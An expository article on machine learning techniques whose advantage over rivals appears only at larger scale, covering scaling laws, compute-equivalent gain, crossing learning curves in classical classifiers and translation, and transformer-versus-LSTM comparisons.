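# Machine learning techniques whose advantage appeared only at large scale

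## How a method can lose in small experiments and win in large ones

In machine learning, researchers fit a computer program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A researcher with an idea for doing this better, such as a new network design or a new way of choosing the examples, usually tests it first in a small experiment against the best existing method and drops it if it does worse. Most of the time this is sensible, but some methods that did no better than their rivals in small experiments, or did worse, pulled ahead once researchers gave them more data, larger models or more computation. The best-known case is the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, and other recorded cases go back to 2001.

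Researchers call a method scale-dependent if its advantage over a rival changes with the size of the training run, and scale-invariant if the advantage stays about the same. The distinction matters because hardly anyone can test an idea at full size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers can typically train a very large model only once, so they have to choose its design beforehand, using smaller runs.

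### Parameters, data and compute

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the model's parameters, the training data and the training compute. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Training data is the text, images or other examples the model learns from; for language models, researchers count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

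For a transformer, the first two measures roughly determine the third. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) therefore estimate training compute as C ≈ 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

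A developer can use the same compute to train a larger model or to train on more data. The language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens; its successor Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula, each took between 5 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. An experiment can be large in data and small in parameters, and a method's advantage may depend on only one of them, so a claim that a method wins "at scale" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure of scale.

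### Loss, scaling laws and small-scale screening

Loss is a model's prediction error on data outside its training set, and lower is better. For language models it is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14 percent.

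Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls with size along a smooth curve, a power law:

L = A · C^(−a)

A formula of this kind, fitted to measured losses, is called a scaling law. The scaling exponent a sets how fast loss falls as scale grows. On a plot of loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, the curve is a straight line with slope −a. The exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues measured about 0.050 for compute, so ten times more compute lowers the loss by only 11 percent. They measured 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data.

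No such line can run all the way down to zero, because text is partly unpredictable even to an ideal reader. Hoffmann and colleagues add a constant to allow for this:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale. The other two terms shrink as parameters and data grow. Including E also changes the exponents, because the loss above E is smaller than the total loss and so falls faster in proportion. This is one reason exponents from different papers often disagree, and comparing them requires knowing how each paper treated E.

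A measured loss also depends on hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. Among the most important are the learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters), the schedule by which the learning rate shrinks during the run, and the batch size (how many examples go into each correction). Their best values shift with model size, so a researcher who copies them from one size to another may be comparing a well-adjusted method with a badly adjusted one. To deal with this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes in short trial runs for each network design, then fitted a separate curve for each design from model size to best learning rate.

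Even careful scaling studies can reach the wrong conclusion. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, about 3.2 times each. They attribute part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of a single learning-rate schedule for all their models. A run on a schedule planned for 130 billion tokens has a worse loss partway through than a run planned to stop at that point, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' runs were also small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

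Small-scale screening means using small training runs to decide which ideas deserve a large one. The large run can be thousands of times bigger. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues had 29 million parameters, and their final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Chinchilla had about 2,400 times as many parameters. Screening is reliable across such a difference in size only if the methods rank in the same order in small and large runs, which depends on their scaling exponents.

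### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to tell whether a 5 percent lower loss is a large improvement or a negligible one. Researchers usually convert the improvement into compute by asking how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. They estimated a single number for each technique, at whatever scale its inventors had used, and left open how the number changes with training compute. Gundlach and colleagues made it a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The new method therefore needs half as much compute as the old one where f is 2, and twice as much where f is 0.5.

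If both methods follow power laws, the function takes a simple form. Let the old method have exponent a and the new one exponent b, and let their curves meet at compute C0, where both have loss L0. Leaving irreducible loss aside for a moment:

old method: L = L0 · (C/C0)^(−a)

new method: L = L0 · (C/C0)^(−b)

By definition the new method, given only C/f, reaches the loss that the old one reaches with C:

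(C/(f·C0))^(−b) = (C/C0)^(−a)

Raising both sides to the power −1/b gives C/(f·C0) = (C/C0)^(a/b), and solving for f gives

f(C) = (C/C0)^(1 − a/b)

When b is larger than a, the power 1 − a/b is positive, so the gain is below 1 for every C smaller than C0 and grows without limit as compute grows. When the exponents are equal, the two lines are parallel and never cross. The gain is then constant, and it equals (old loss / new loss)^(1/a). With a = 0.10, even a method whose loss is only 5 percent lower at every scale matches the old method given about 1.7 times the compute.

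Adding the irreducible loss back changes nothing if it is the same for both methods, because it cancels. But it matters if the new method levels off at a loss that the old method eventually beats. Beyond that point, no amount of compute lets the new method match the old one, so f is undefined.

For example, with invented values of a = 0.10, b = 0.125 and C0 = 10^18 FLOP, 1 − a/b = 0.2.

| Compute for the old method (FLOP) | Compute the new method needs to match it | f(C) | New method's loss at equal compute |
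|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.5 × 10^16 | 0.40 | 12% higher |
| 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^17 | 0.63 | 6% higher |
| 10^18 | 10^18 | 1 | equal |
| 10^20 | 4 × 10^19 | 2.5 | 11% lower |
| 10^23 | 10^22 | 10 | 25% lower |

Suppose a new method needs 2.5 times as much compute as the old one to reach the same loss at 10^16 FLOP, but only a tenth as much at 10^23 FLOP. A laboratory that screens ideas at 10^16 FLOP would drop it. At 10^17 FLOP the new method still needs 1.6 times as much compute, but the smaller gap is a hint that it may win at larger scale. Detecting this trend requires tests at two or more sizes, and loss measurements precise enough to show that the gap has changed.

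Poor tuning can make a new method appear to overtake an old one much later than it should. Suppose a laboratory has tuned the old method for years and the new one only briefly, so that the new one needs 3 times as much compute as it should at every scale. It then draws level only when its real gain reaches a factor of 3. If that gain grows as compute to the power of 0.2, this takes 3^5, or about 240, times more compute, which moves the apparent crossover from 10^18 to about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. In general, when two flat curves differ little in slope, a modest difference in tuning moves their crossover a long way. Neglecting the old method can bring the crossover forward by just as much.

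The same sensitivity affects extrapolation. If b were 0.115 or 0.135 in the invented example, with the meeting point unchanged, the gain at 10^23 would be about 4.5 or 20. From real measurements, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the language-model innovations they studied gave a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times at 2023 compute budgets. When they changed the gap between their two main exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the estimate became 485 or 35,860.

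The measured gain also depends on which method's compute is held fixed. Davidson and colleagues fix the improved model's compute and ask how much the unimproved model would need to match it, whereas f(C) fixes the old method's compute. The two definitions agree when a method's gain is the same at every scale. In the invented example, where the gain varies with scale, they give gains of 18 and 10 respectively at 10^23 FLOP.

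The algebra does not explain why a method with the better exponent should start out behind. One common explanation is inductive bias, an assumption about the data that is built into a model's design. An image model that assumes neighbouring pixels belong together does not have to learn this from examples, which helps when examples are few. A model without the assumption has to learn it from data, but given enough data it can also learn regularities that the assumption would have ruled out. This explanation is plausible for some methods but has little to do with others, such as changes to the learning-rate schedule.

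### Crossovers, widening gaps and thresholds

People who say a method "only works at scale" may mean any of three patterns. In a crossover, the new method is worse at small scale and better at large scale. In a widening gap, it is slightly better at small scale and far better at large scale. In a threshold, it has no effect below some size and a clear effect above it. The evidence is strongest for widening gaps and weakest for thresholds.

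The same mathematics covers a gap that widens across every size tested, which happens when C0 lies below the smallest run. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) plot capability against the logarithm of training compute. On this chart, a scale-invariant improvement raises the whole line by the same amount, while a scale-dependent one can change its slope. They assumed a uniform rise in their own estimates and left measuring the slope for later work. Epoch AI (2025) made the same assumption in *GATE*, a model of AI's economic effects that multiplies all compute by one factor for better software, and lists this as a limitation. Gundlach and colleagues measured slopes by training transformers and an older network design at many sizes, using the same tuning procedure for each, and found that the gap between them widened within the range tested. This is good evidence,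 but the range was small and everything beyond it is extrapolation. Small experiments would have favored a method of this kind but understated its advantage, perhaps by so much that nobody paid for the larger run.

Crossovers do more damage to screening because the small experiment picks the wrong method. They are also harder to establish. A convincing case requires running both methods on both sides of the crossover point and tuning their hyperparameters with equal care, because slightly worse tuning of one method can move that point a hundredfold. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that hurt at small scale and help at large scale, but their experiments do not provide a convincing case. A method can also help in small runs and hurt in large ones, as some have claimed about filtering training data.

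The formula above does not produce a threshold, because two power laws cross gradually. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy model that comes closer to one. Let T be training compute and A the quality of the algorithm, and let capability equal T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. While T is below A, capability is T², and a better algorithm adds nothing. Once T passes the old algorithm's A, that algorithm's capability grows only in proportion to T, and a better one starts to help. They present this as an extreme case and did not fit it to data.

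The limited evidence for real thresholds comes mostly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Davidson and colleagues observe that these often become effective only when models are sufficiently large. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to a correct answer, so it has nothing to strengthen in a model too small to ever answer correctly. Even so, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) rates the evidence on reinforcement learning as suggestive and inconclusive, and no published work gives a clean f(C) for it. Experiments on these techniques also usually report the share of tasks solved, not loss. If a test gives credit only for complete answers, scores can stay near zero while the model improves steadily, so an apparent threshold may be an artifact of the test.

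## Learning curves that cross: early evidence, 2001 to 2019

Researchers were recording crossovers in simple statistical methods by 2001, before the rise of large neural networks. They used learning curves, which plot a method's error against the number of training examples. Scale in these studies means the amount of training data. Compute was not a constraint for these methods, so the question was how many examples a method needed before it overtook its rival.

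Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, criticized language processing researchers for still developing and comparing algorithms on a million words or less for most core tasks. Hundreds of billions of words were already online. Banko and Brill chose the task of picking the right word from a set that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right choice, so nobody has to label examples by hand. They could therefore train several learning algorithms on up to a billion words, about a thousand times the usual amount.

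Testing algorithms only at a million words misses any crossover that happens with more text. It can also waste effort even when their order never changes, because the gap between two algorithms at a million words may be smaller than what either would gain from a thousand times more text.

### Why naive Bayes starts ahead of logistic regression

In the same year, *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) gave a theoretical explanation for one such crossing. It compared two standard ways of sorting examples into classes, for example to separate spam from ordinary email by the words each message contains.

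A naive Bayes spam filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. To classify a new message, it combines these frequencies using Bayes' rule, treating the words as independent within each class. Statisticians call this approach generative because it models how each class produces its examples. Logistic regression instead gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words present, and converts the sum into a probability of spam. Training adjusts all the weights together until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible. This approach is called discriminative because it models only the boundary between the classes.

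With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, which depends on an assumption that is usually false. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give the case of two features that carry the same information. Suppose "wire" and "transfer" always occur together, and the pair is four times as common in spam as in ordinary mail. A third word, a colleague's name, is eight times as common in ordinary mail. If spam and ordinary mail are equally frequent, and the name occurs independently of the pair, a message with all three words has odds of 4 to 8 of being spam, so it is probably ordinary. Naive Bayes counts the pair's evidence twice, once for each word, so it gets odds of 16 to 8 and calls the message spam. More data does not help, because every frequency it uses is already correct. Logistic regression can give each of the two words half the weight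 and get the right answer.

With little data, the simplicity of naive Bayes becomes an advantage. It only has to estimate frequencies, one at a time, and a frequency settles down quickly. With n words and two classes there are 2n frequencies to estimate. If m examples of each class are available, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) says that any one estimate is off by more than ε with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2ε²m). Adding this up over all 2n frequencies, every one of them is within ε of its true value, except with probability δ, as soon as

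m ≥ ln(4n/δ) / (2ε²)

The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of words. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 100 words require about 450 examples of each class and 10,000 words about 680, so 100 times as many words require only about 1.5 times as many examples. For logistic regression, which has to fit all its weights jointly, the number of examples in the corresponding guarantee grows in proportion to the number of words, so the same increase may require 100 times as many examples.

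This sketch is incomplete because accurate frequency estimates do not guarantee accurate classifications: n small errors can add up to a large one. The argument holds if the total evidence in a typical message also grows with the number of words, which is plausible for text but not certain. Both results also give an amount of data that is sufficient, and a method may need less in practice.

As training data grows, the error of naive Bayes falls quickly but levels off too high, while that of logistic regression falls slowly to a lower level, so the curves cross. Ng and Jordan report seeing this in repeated experiments, though they claim only that it can often happen. Where the independence assumption of naive Bayes holds, the two methods converge on the same classifier, and logistic regression never gains an advantage in final error. Ng and Jordan were arguing against the common belief that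 discriminative methods such as logistic regression are almost always preferable, which misled people who had little data.

Naive Bayes levels off at an error that logistic regression eventually beats. Past that point, no amount of extra data would let naive Bayes match logistic regression, so here too the gain cannot be expressed as a multiple of the data.

### Crossings across many datasets

In *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (2003), Perlich, Provost and Simonoff compared logistic regression with decision trees, which classify an example by applying a series of tests, each depending on the result of the last. They drew learning curves for both methods on 36 datasets, measuring accuracy and how well the predicted probabilities ranked the cases. Logistic regression did better on smaller training sets, and trees did better on larger ones.

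Perlich and colleagues found that the reversal often occurred within a single domain as the training set grew, so it did not arise only because the small datasets happened to hold simpler problems. The usual explanation resembles Ng and Jordan's. Logistic regression fits a simple function that a few extra examples hardly change, but it cannot represent patterns in which one feature matters only in combination with another. A tree can represent these patterns, but it searches a much larger set of possible models, so with few examples it tends to fit chance patterns in the sample.

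By 2021 such crossings were familiar enough that *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of the field, used a pair of crossing curves as its first illustration. Measuring how common they are requires testing many methods on many datasets. *LCDB 1.0* (Mohr, Viering and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Learning Curve Database for this purpose, covering 20 classification methods and nominally 246 datasets. Training sets start at 16 examples and grow by a factor of about 1.4 at each step, and each point on a curve combines results from 25 different splits of the data.

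Mohr and colleagues estimated, for each pair of methods, the probability that the one that starts out worse finishes better on the full data. They did not give an overall count of crossings. The strongest methods, gradient boosting and random forests, both combine many decision trees. They have a high probability of overtaking a rival that starts out ahead, and are rarely overtaken themselves. The perceptron, a very simple linear classifier, almost never overtakes a method that starts out better, and it often loses its lead when it starts out ahead.

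These probabilities depend on the smallest and largest training sets used. At 16 examples many methods are barely better than guessing, so a method that "starts worse" may be behind by an amount that means little. Some curves were still falling at the largest training set, and those pairs might have crossed with more data.

A laboratory could try to predict a crossing by fitting a formula to the early part of each curve. Mohr and colleagues tested fifteen formulas against a baseline that repeats the last error seen. With the first 5 percent of the data, the best formula had an average rank of 6.5 among the sixteen options and the baseline 7.3, a small advantage at the stage when a laboratory would want a prediction. With 80 percent of the data, the baseline beat all the formulas, as one would expect once the curves had flattened.

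*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) enlarged the database to 32 methods and 265 datasets, with four times as many training-set sizes. (It also reported that the first edition had curves for at most 196 datasets.) Yan and colleagues then tested how crossing curves affect the choice of a method. They ran successive halving, an automated form of small-scale screening that trains all candidates on a little data, drops the worst, gives the survivors more data, and repeats. Among five methods whose curves rarely cross, it almost always picked the best or the runner-up. Among five whose curves often cross, it did so less often, and its pick was further from the best. Because Yan and colleagues chose the two groups for how often their curves cross, the experiment measures how much crossings harm the choice, but not how often a typical screening would encounter them.

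About 15 percent of the curves in the new edition were also irregular by a strict statistical test. Error rose for a stretch as data was added on some curves, and stayed flat before falling suddenly on others. TabNet, a neural network for data in tables, had the most irregular curves, on 74 percent of datasets. It did poorly on small training sets and well on large ones. Yan and colleagues suspect that its designers built it for large datasets and that its default settings do not suit small ones.

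That suspicion applies to the whole database. Both editions ran the methods on default settings at every size, and Yan and colleagues left a tuned version for later because the untuned one had already taken 800,000 processor-hours. Some of the recorded crossings may therefore come from defaults that suit one end of the size range. The first edition also did not rescale the input features, which it notes may have put methods such as nearest neighbours at a disadvantage. Finding out how much tuning can change a crossover requires retuning the losing method in a well-documented case, as was done in machine translation.

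### Neural and phrase-based translation

Until the mid-2010s, the standard approach to machine translation was phrase-based. A phrase-based system extracts pairs of matching phrases from parallel text (the same sentences in two languages), estimates how likely each pairing is, and assembles a translation using a language model that scores how natural the output sounds. A neural system is a single network trained to read the source sentence and produce the translation word by word. By 2016 neural systems were winning the public competitions, but they reportedly did badly for languages with little parallel text.

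*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared neural and phrase-based translation systems trained on different amounts of the same data. The full set had 385.7 million words of English paired with Spanish, and the smaller sets were a half of it, a quarter, and so on down to 1/1024. The translations were scored in BLEU, which measures how far their word sequences overlap with those in a human reference, from 0 to 100. At the smallest size, about 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based system 16.4. On the full set, the neural system scored 31.1 and the phrase-based system 28.4.

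"Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation" (2017) compares neural and phrase-based English-to-Spanish systems trained on the same amounts of text. The smallest training set on which the neural system scored higher had 24.1 million words, with a BLEU score of 25.7 against 24.7, and the curves on the paper's chart cross at about 15 million. Below a few million words, the neural system produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the source. Given "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama", the version with the least training data produced a Spanish phrase meaning "a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination".

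The phrase-based system's score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data, gaining 12 points over ten doublings, or 1.2 points per doubling. Earlier work had led Koehn and Knowles to expect a steady gain of this sort. They attribute the steeper neural curve to the network's ability to treat similar words alike and to its use of the whole input sentence and all the output it has already produced. A phrase-based system has little information about phrases that are missing from its training data.

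The crossover point depends partly on whether the phrase-based system learns only from parallel text. Phrase-based systems can also learn from text in the target language alone, which is far easier to find. When Koehn and Knowles added a language model built from 2 billion words of such text, the phrase-based score on the full data rose from 28.4 to 30.4, which cut the neural lead from 2.7 points to 0.7. The crossover for that pair of systems must therefore come at a much larger amount of parallel text.

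A second experiment in the same paper shows that the type of text matters as well as the amount. Koehn and Knowles trained German–English systems separately on five kinds of text and tested each on its own kind. On computer documentation, with only 3.0 million words, the neural system won by 42.1 to 39.8. On legal text, with 18.1 million words, it lost by 31.1 to 34.4. A single crossover at 15 million words would have predicted the opposite in both cases. The neural system won on the two collections with the shortest sentences, computer documentation and film subtitles, and Koehn and Knowles found elsewhere that it falls behind on very long sentences. With only five collections, the link with sentence length may be a coincidence.

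### Tuning the neural system for small data

Koehn and Knowles ran the neural system on the default settings of a standard toolkit, with the same vocabulary limit at every dataset size. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that these settings were typical for large datasets and nobody had adapted them to small ones. They repeated the comparison on German–English transcripts of TED talks, using between 100,000 and 3.2 million words. They started with roughly Koehn and Knowles's settings and added changes one after another.

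| System | BLEU at 100,000 words | BLEU at 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, earlier settings | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| + newer architecture and training methods | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| + smaller vocabulary | 12.1 | not reported |
| + smaller batches | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| + heavier dropout | 15.9 | 33.6 |
| + other settings (learning rate, depth and so on) | 16.6 | 32.8 |

The first two rows reproduce the earlier result, in which the neural system with the old settings lost to the phrase-based one at every size, including 3.2 million words. In the last row, the tuned neural system won at every size tested. Retuning on the same data therefore lowered the crossover, if one still exists, by a factor of more than 30, from above 3.2 million words to below 100,000.

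Most of the changes make sense for a system with few examples. A neural translation system splits rare words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary is large and the text small, many pieces occur too rarely for the network to learn what they mean, so Sennrich and Zhang cut the number of English and German pieces from about 14,000 to about 2,000. Dropout stops a network from memorising a small training set by switching off random parts of it during training, and their version also dropped whole words.

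The neural system led by only 0.7 points at 100,000 words, while repeated runs of the same system varied by 0.2 to 0.3, and neither system translates well at that size. Sennrich and Zhang also put most of their effort into the neural system. They gave it a newer architecture and better settings, while the phrase-based system got its usual automatic weight tuning and no extra target-language text. They defend leaving out that text because neural systems could also use it by 2019, which is fair, but they did not test both systems with it. However, they tuned the neural system with a narrow search that relied partly on intuition, so its best possible score may be higher.

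Their Korean–English experiment also supports this conclusion. They reused the settings chosen for 100,000 German–English words without retuning, and with 2.3 million words the neural system scored 10.4, up from 2.9 on the old settings, against 6.6 for the phrase-based system. The size of the shift also fits Koehn and Knowles's own curves, in which the neural lead grew from 1.0 point at 24.1 million words to 2.7 points at 385.7 million, or about 0.4 points for each doubling of the data. Because the lead grew so slowly, the 6 points gained from the newer architecture and training methods at 3.2 million words could easily move the crossover a long way.

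(Sennrich and Zhang describe the earlier crossover as lying above 100 million words. That does not match the 15 to 24 million that Koehn and Knowles report, and may refer to the phrase-based system with the large language model.)

Koehn and Knowles measured the crossover between one neural recipe and one phrase-based recipe, where a recipe includes the vocabulary, dropout, batch size and any extra data. Their numbers were correct for that pair, but they don't describe neural translation in general, so it would be a mistake to cite them when advising someone with a million words of parallel text against using neural translation. Better training recipes later had a similar effect in image recognition, where they let transformers catch up with older networks on much less data.

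A recipe tuned on a small dataset can also do worse on a large one. Sennrich and Zhang chose the final adjustments in the table for 100,000 words, where they raised the score by 0.7 points. At 3.2 million words, the same adjustments lowered it by 0.8. They kept those settings at all sizes for simplicity, and the neural system still won. In a closer contest, reusing settings tuned on little data would have made the neural system appear to gain less from more data than it does. Retuning both methods at each size would avoid this, but it multiplies the compute needed for an experiment that most people run because it needs little.

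Tuning probably cannot remove every crossing. Naive Bayes ends up with a higher error because its independence assumption makes it count related evidence twice, whatever the settings. Tuning can still move the point where logistic regression overtakes it, for instance by penalising large weights so that logistic regression does better on few examples. In the translation case, whether the curves crossed at all depended on the settings, at least with 100,000 or more words of training data.

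## Transformers against recurrent networks, 2017 to 2025

The neural translation systems of 2016 were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, which processes all the words at once, and it beat the best recurrent systems in their translation tests without needing an enormous model. Well-tuned recurrent networks were still setting records on small collections of text that year, and later experiments suggest that the transformer's lead over them grows with training compute. Those experiments were mostly small, and the largest estimates of the lead come from extending fitted lines far beyond the data.

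### How an LSTM and a transformer process text

A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size list of numbers, its state, and updates the list at every token. The standard type was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997. In a common simplified version, each number in its memory changes by the rule

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + (1 − f_t) · z_t

Here c_t is the memory after token t, and z_t is new content that the network computes from the token and its own previous output. The forget gate f_t, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step, sets how much of the old memory the network keeps. If f stays at 0.99, about 37 percent of the original content remains after 100 tokens, and if it stays at 0.9, almost none does. Everything the network uses from earlier text has to pass through this memory, which stays the same size as the text gets longer.

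A transformer stores a separate representation of every token instead. Its attention layers compute three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. To process token t, the layer multiplies the query of t with the key of every token up to t, which gives a score for each. It converts the scores into weights w that add up to 1 and takes the weighted sum of the values v:

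output_t = Σ w_(t,s) · v_s, summed over all s ≤ t

Distance does not matter in this sum, so a name 900 tokens back can have as much weight as the previous word. A text of T tokens requires about T²/2 comparisons, while a recurrent network needs only T updates. But the comparisons do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can make them all at the same time, whereas an LSTM must compute c_(t−1) before c_t.

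The transformer could therefore have two advantages over the recurrent network. Direct access to earlier tokens could give it a lower loss for the same number of operations, a statistical advantage. Parallel processing could also let it carry out more operations in the same time on the same chips. Comparing the two networks at equal FLOP measures only the statistical advantage.

### Well-tuned LSTMs on small text collections

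The small benchmarks of 2017 were poorly suited to showing either advantage. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) reported results on Penn Treebank, which has about a million words, on WikiText-2, which is about twice as large, and on 90 million characters of Wikipedia. It compared the LSTM with two newer recurrent designs whose inventors had reported better scores, the recurrent highway network and NAS, which an automated search had selected from thousands of designs.

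Language-model papers of the time reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 60 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were picking from 60 equally likely words. Melis and colleagues gave every design the same parameter budgets and used an automatic tuner to choose the learning rate, the dropout and a few other settings. The tuner needed about 1,500 trial runs for one of the LSTMs.

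"On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models" (2017) reported a perplexity of 58.3 on Penn Treebank for a tuned LSTM with 24 million parameters, compared with 78.4 for an LSTM of the same size from 2014 (lower is better). After the same tuning, the LSTM also beat two newer designs, the recurrent highway network (62.2) and a cell found by neural architecture search (59.7). The paper estimated that a difference of 1.0 is larger than chance variation between runs. Most of the progress that researchers had credited to new designs came from better tuning.

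Settings chosen for Penn Treebank did not carry over well to WikiText-2, a corpus only twice as large. Retuning a one-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters for WikiText-2 lowered its perplexity from 83.2 to 69.1. This 14-point difference is larger than the gap between the LSTM and either newer design. NAS, which an automated search had selected on Penn Treebank, did relatively worse on other data. Melis and colleagues suspected that the search had overfitted to Penn Treebank, though they had not tested deeper versions of NAS.

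Experiments of this size could not have revealed a method that needs large models to do well. Going from 10 to 24 million parameters lowered the best LSTM's perplexity on Penn Treebank only from 59.6 to 58.3, because a million words are too few to make use of the extra parameters. Performance depended mainly on preventing the network from memorising its training set. Melis and colleagues did not test a transformer, so their study is not evidence that an LSTM would beat one on little data. It does show that a well-tuned LSTM was a strong baseline for a transformer to beat, and that the same baseline looks weak when tuned carelessly.

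### Where in a text the LSTM falls behind

Kaplan and colleagues moved the comparison to a far larger dataset, 23 billion tokens of web text. They trained both transformers and LSTMs on it with a context length (the number of tokens the network processes as one sequence) of 1,024. They then measured the loss separately for tokens at different positions in the sequence.

At the same number of parameters, the LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. This fits the difference in design. An LSTM's fixed-size state can easily hold the first ten words of a text, but after 800 words it may have overwritten a useful name or phrase from the beginning, which a transformer can retrieve directly through attention.

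Two further measurements on transformers suggest why their lead might grow with scale. Loss falls as a power law in a token's position in the sequence, and Kaplan and colleagues found that the exponent is larger for larger models, so they gain more from extra context. They also found that a transformer learns short-range patterns first and long-range ones only later in training. A small model, or one that stops training early, may therefore learn only the patterns that an LSTM handles just as well. If so, sequence length is also a form of scale, and a small experiment on short texts would understate the transformer's advantage both because it is small and because its sequences are short. Nobody has tested this directly. The comparison with LSTMs is also in parameters, so it gives no compute-equivalent gain.

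### Speech: a crossover that is partly a forecast

The clearest claim of a crossover between the two designs comes from speech. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained networks on 23,000 hours of voice commands recorded in people's homes. They cut the sound into 100 slices per second, and the networks learned to predict the next slices from the previous ones. The networks were identical except for the middle part, which was either a stack of LSTM layers or a transformer.

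For each design, they trained models of several sizes and recorded the lowest loss any of them reached at each level of compute. They fitted these lowest losses with a power law plus a constant for the irreducible loss, which was 0.306 for both designs. The loss above that constant fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers. Halving it therefore takes about 64 times as much compute for an LSTM and about 34 times as much for a transformer.

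The LSTMs did better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol write that the transformer will eventually be more efficient if the trends continue. They are projecting from two measured results, the LSTM's lead at small sizes and the difference in slope.

The transformer would overtake the LSTM gradually. With exponents of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, the compute-equivalent gain grows as compute to the power of 1 − 0.167/0.197, or about 0.15, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.4. The transformer would need half as much compute as the LSTM only at about 95 times the crossover point. If poor tuning made one network need 1.5 times as much compute, the crossover would shift about 14-fold. Droppo and Elibol chose the best ratio of width to depth for each design, which removes one source of unfairness, but they describe a single learning-rate schedule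 for all their models. The slopes are therefore better evidence than any particular crossover point.

### Language models with fewer than 30 million parameters

Gundlach and colleagues ran the most direct comparison on text. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text, using 40 tokens per parameter and tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND formula, and the largest transformer run took about twice that. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from every measurement and fitted power laws to the best results at 10^16 FLOP and above.

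The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a transformer with current design choices. A 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the difference came from the original design. The gain over the LSTM grows as compute to the power of about 0.28, so it almost doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues give the compute ratio between the two architectures at several points, but these figures differ greatly in reliability. At a loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the irreducible part), the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer according to their fitted lines, but 5.9 times according to the actual training curves. Both networks still predict poorly at this loss, typically giving the right token a probability of 0.5 percent.

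At a loss of 4.4 the ratio rises to 29. This figure seems to depend on extrapolation, because by the published fit an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach that loss, roughly eight times the compute of the largest LSTM run. The third figure, about 77 at 2017 compute levels, is extrapolated much further. On the fitted lines, a gain of that size corresponds to an LSTM run of a few times 10^19 FLOP, several hundred times larger than any in the study. Most of the study's estimate of total progress up to 2023 comes from extending the same lines further still.

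| Gap between LSTM and transformer | Where it applies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 times | loss of 5.3 | training curves |
| 7.9 times | loss of 5.3 | fitted lines, near the lower end of the data |
| 29 times | loss of 4.4 | fitted lines, apparently beyond the largest LSTM run |
| 77 times | compute levels of 2017 | fitted lines, far beyond the data |

Two earlier estimates by other researchers, 60 times and 20 to 50 times, are of the same order as the 77, which makes the extrapolation more believable, although those estimates are rough too. Gundlach and colleagues also cite evidence against it from 2017 and 2022 work that found little difference in scaling exponents between designs.

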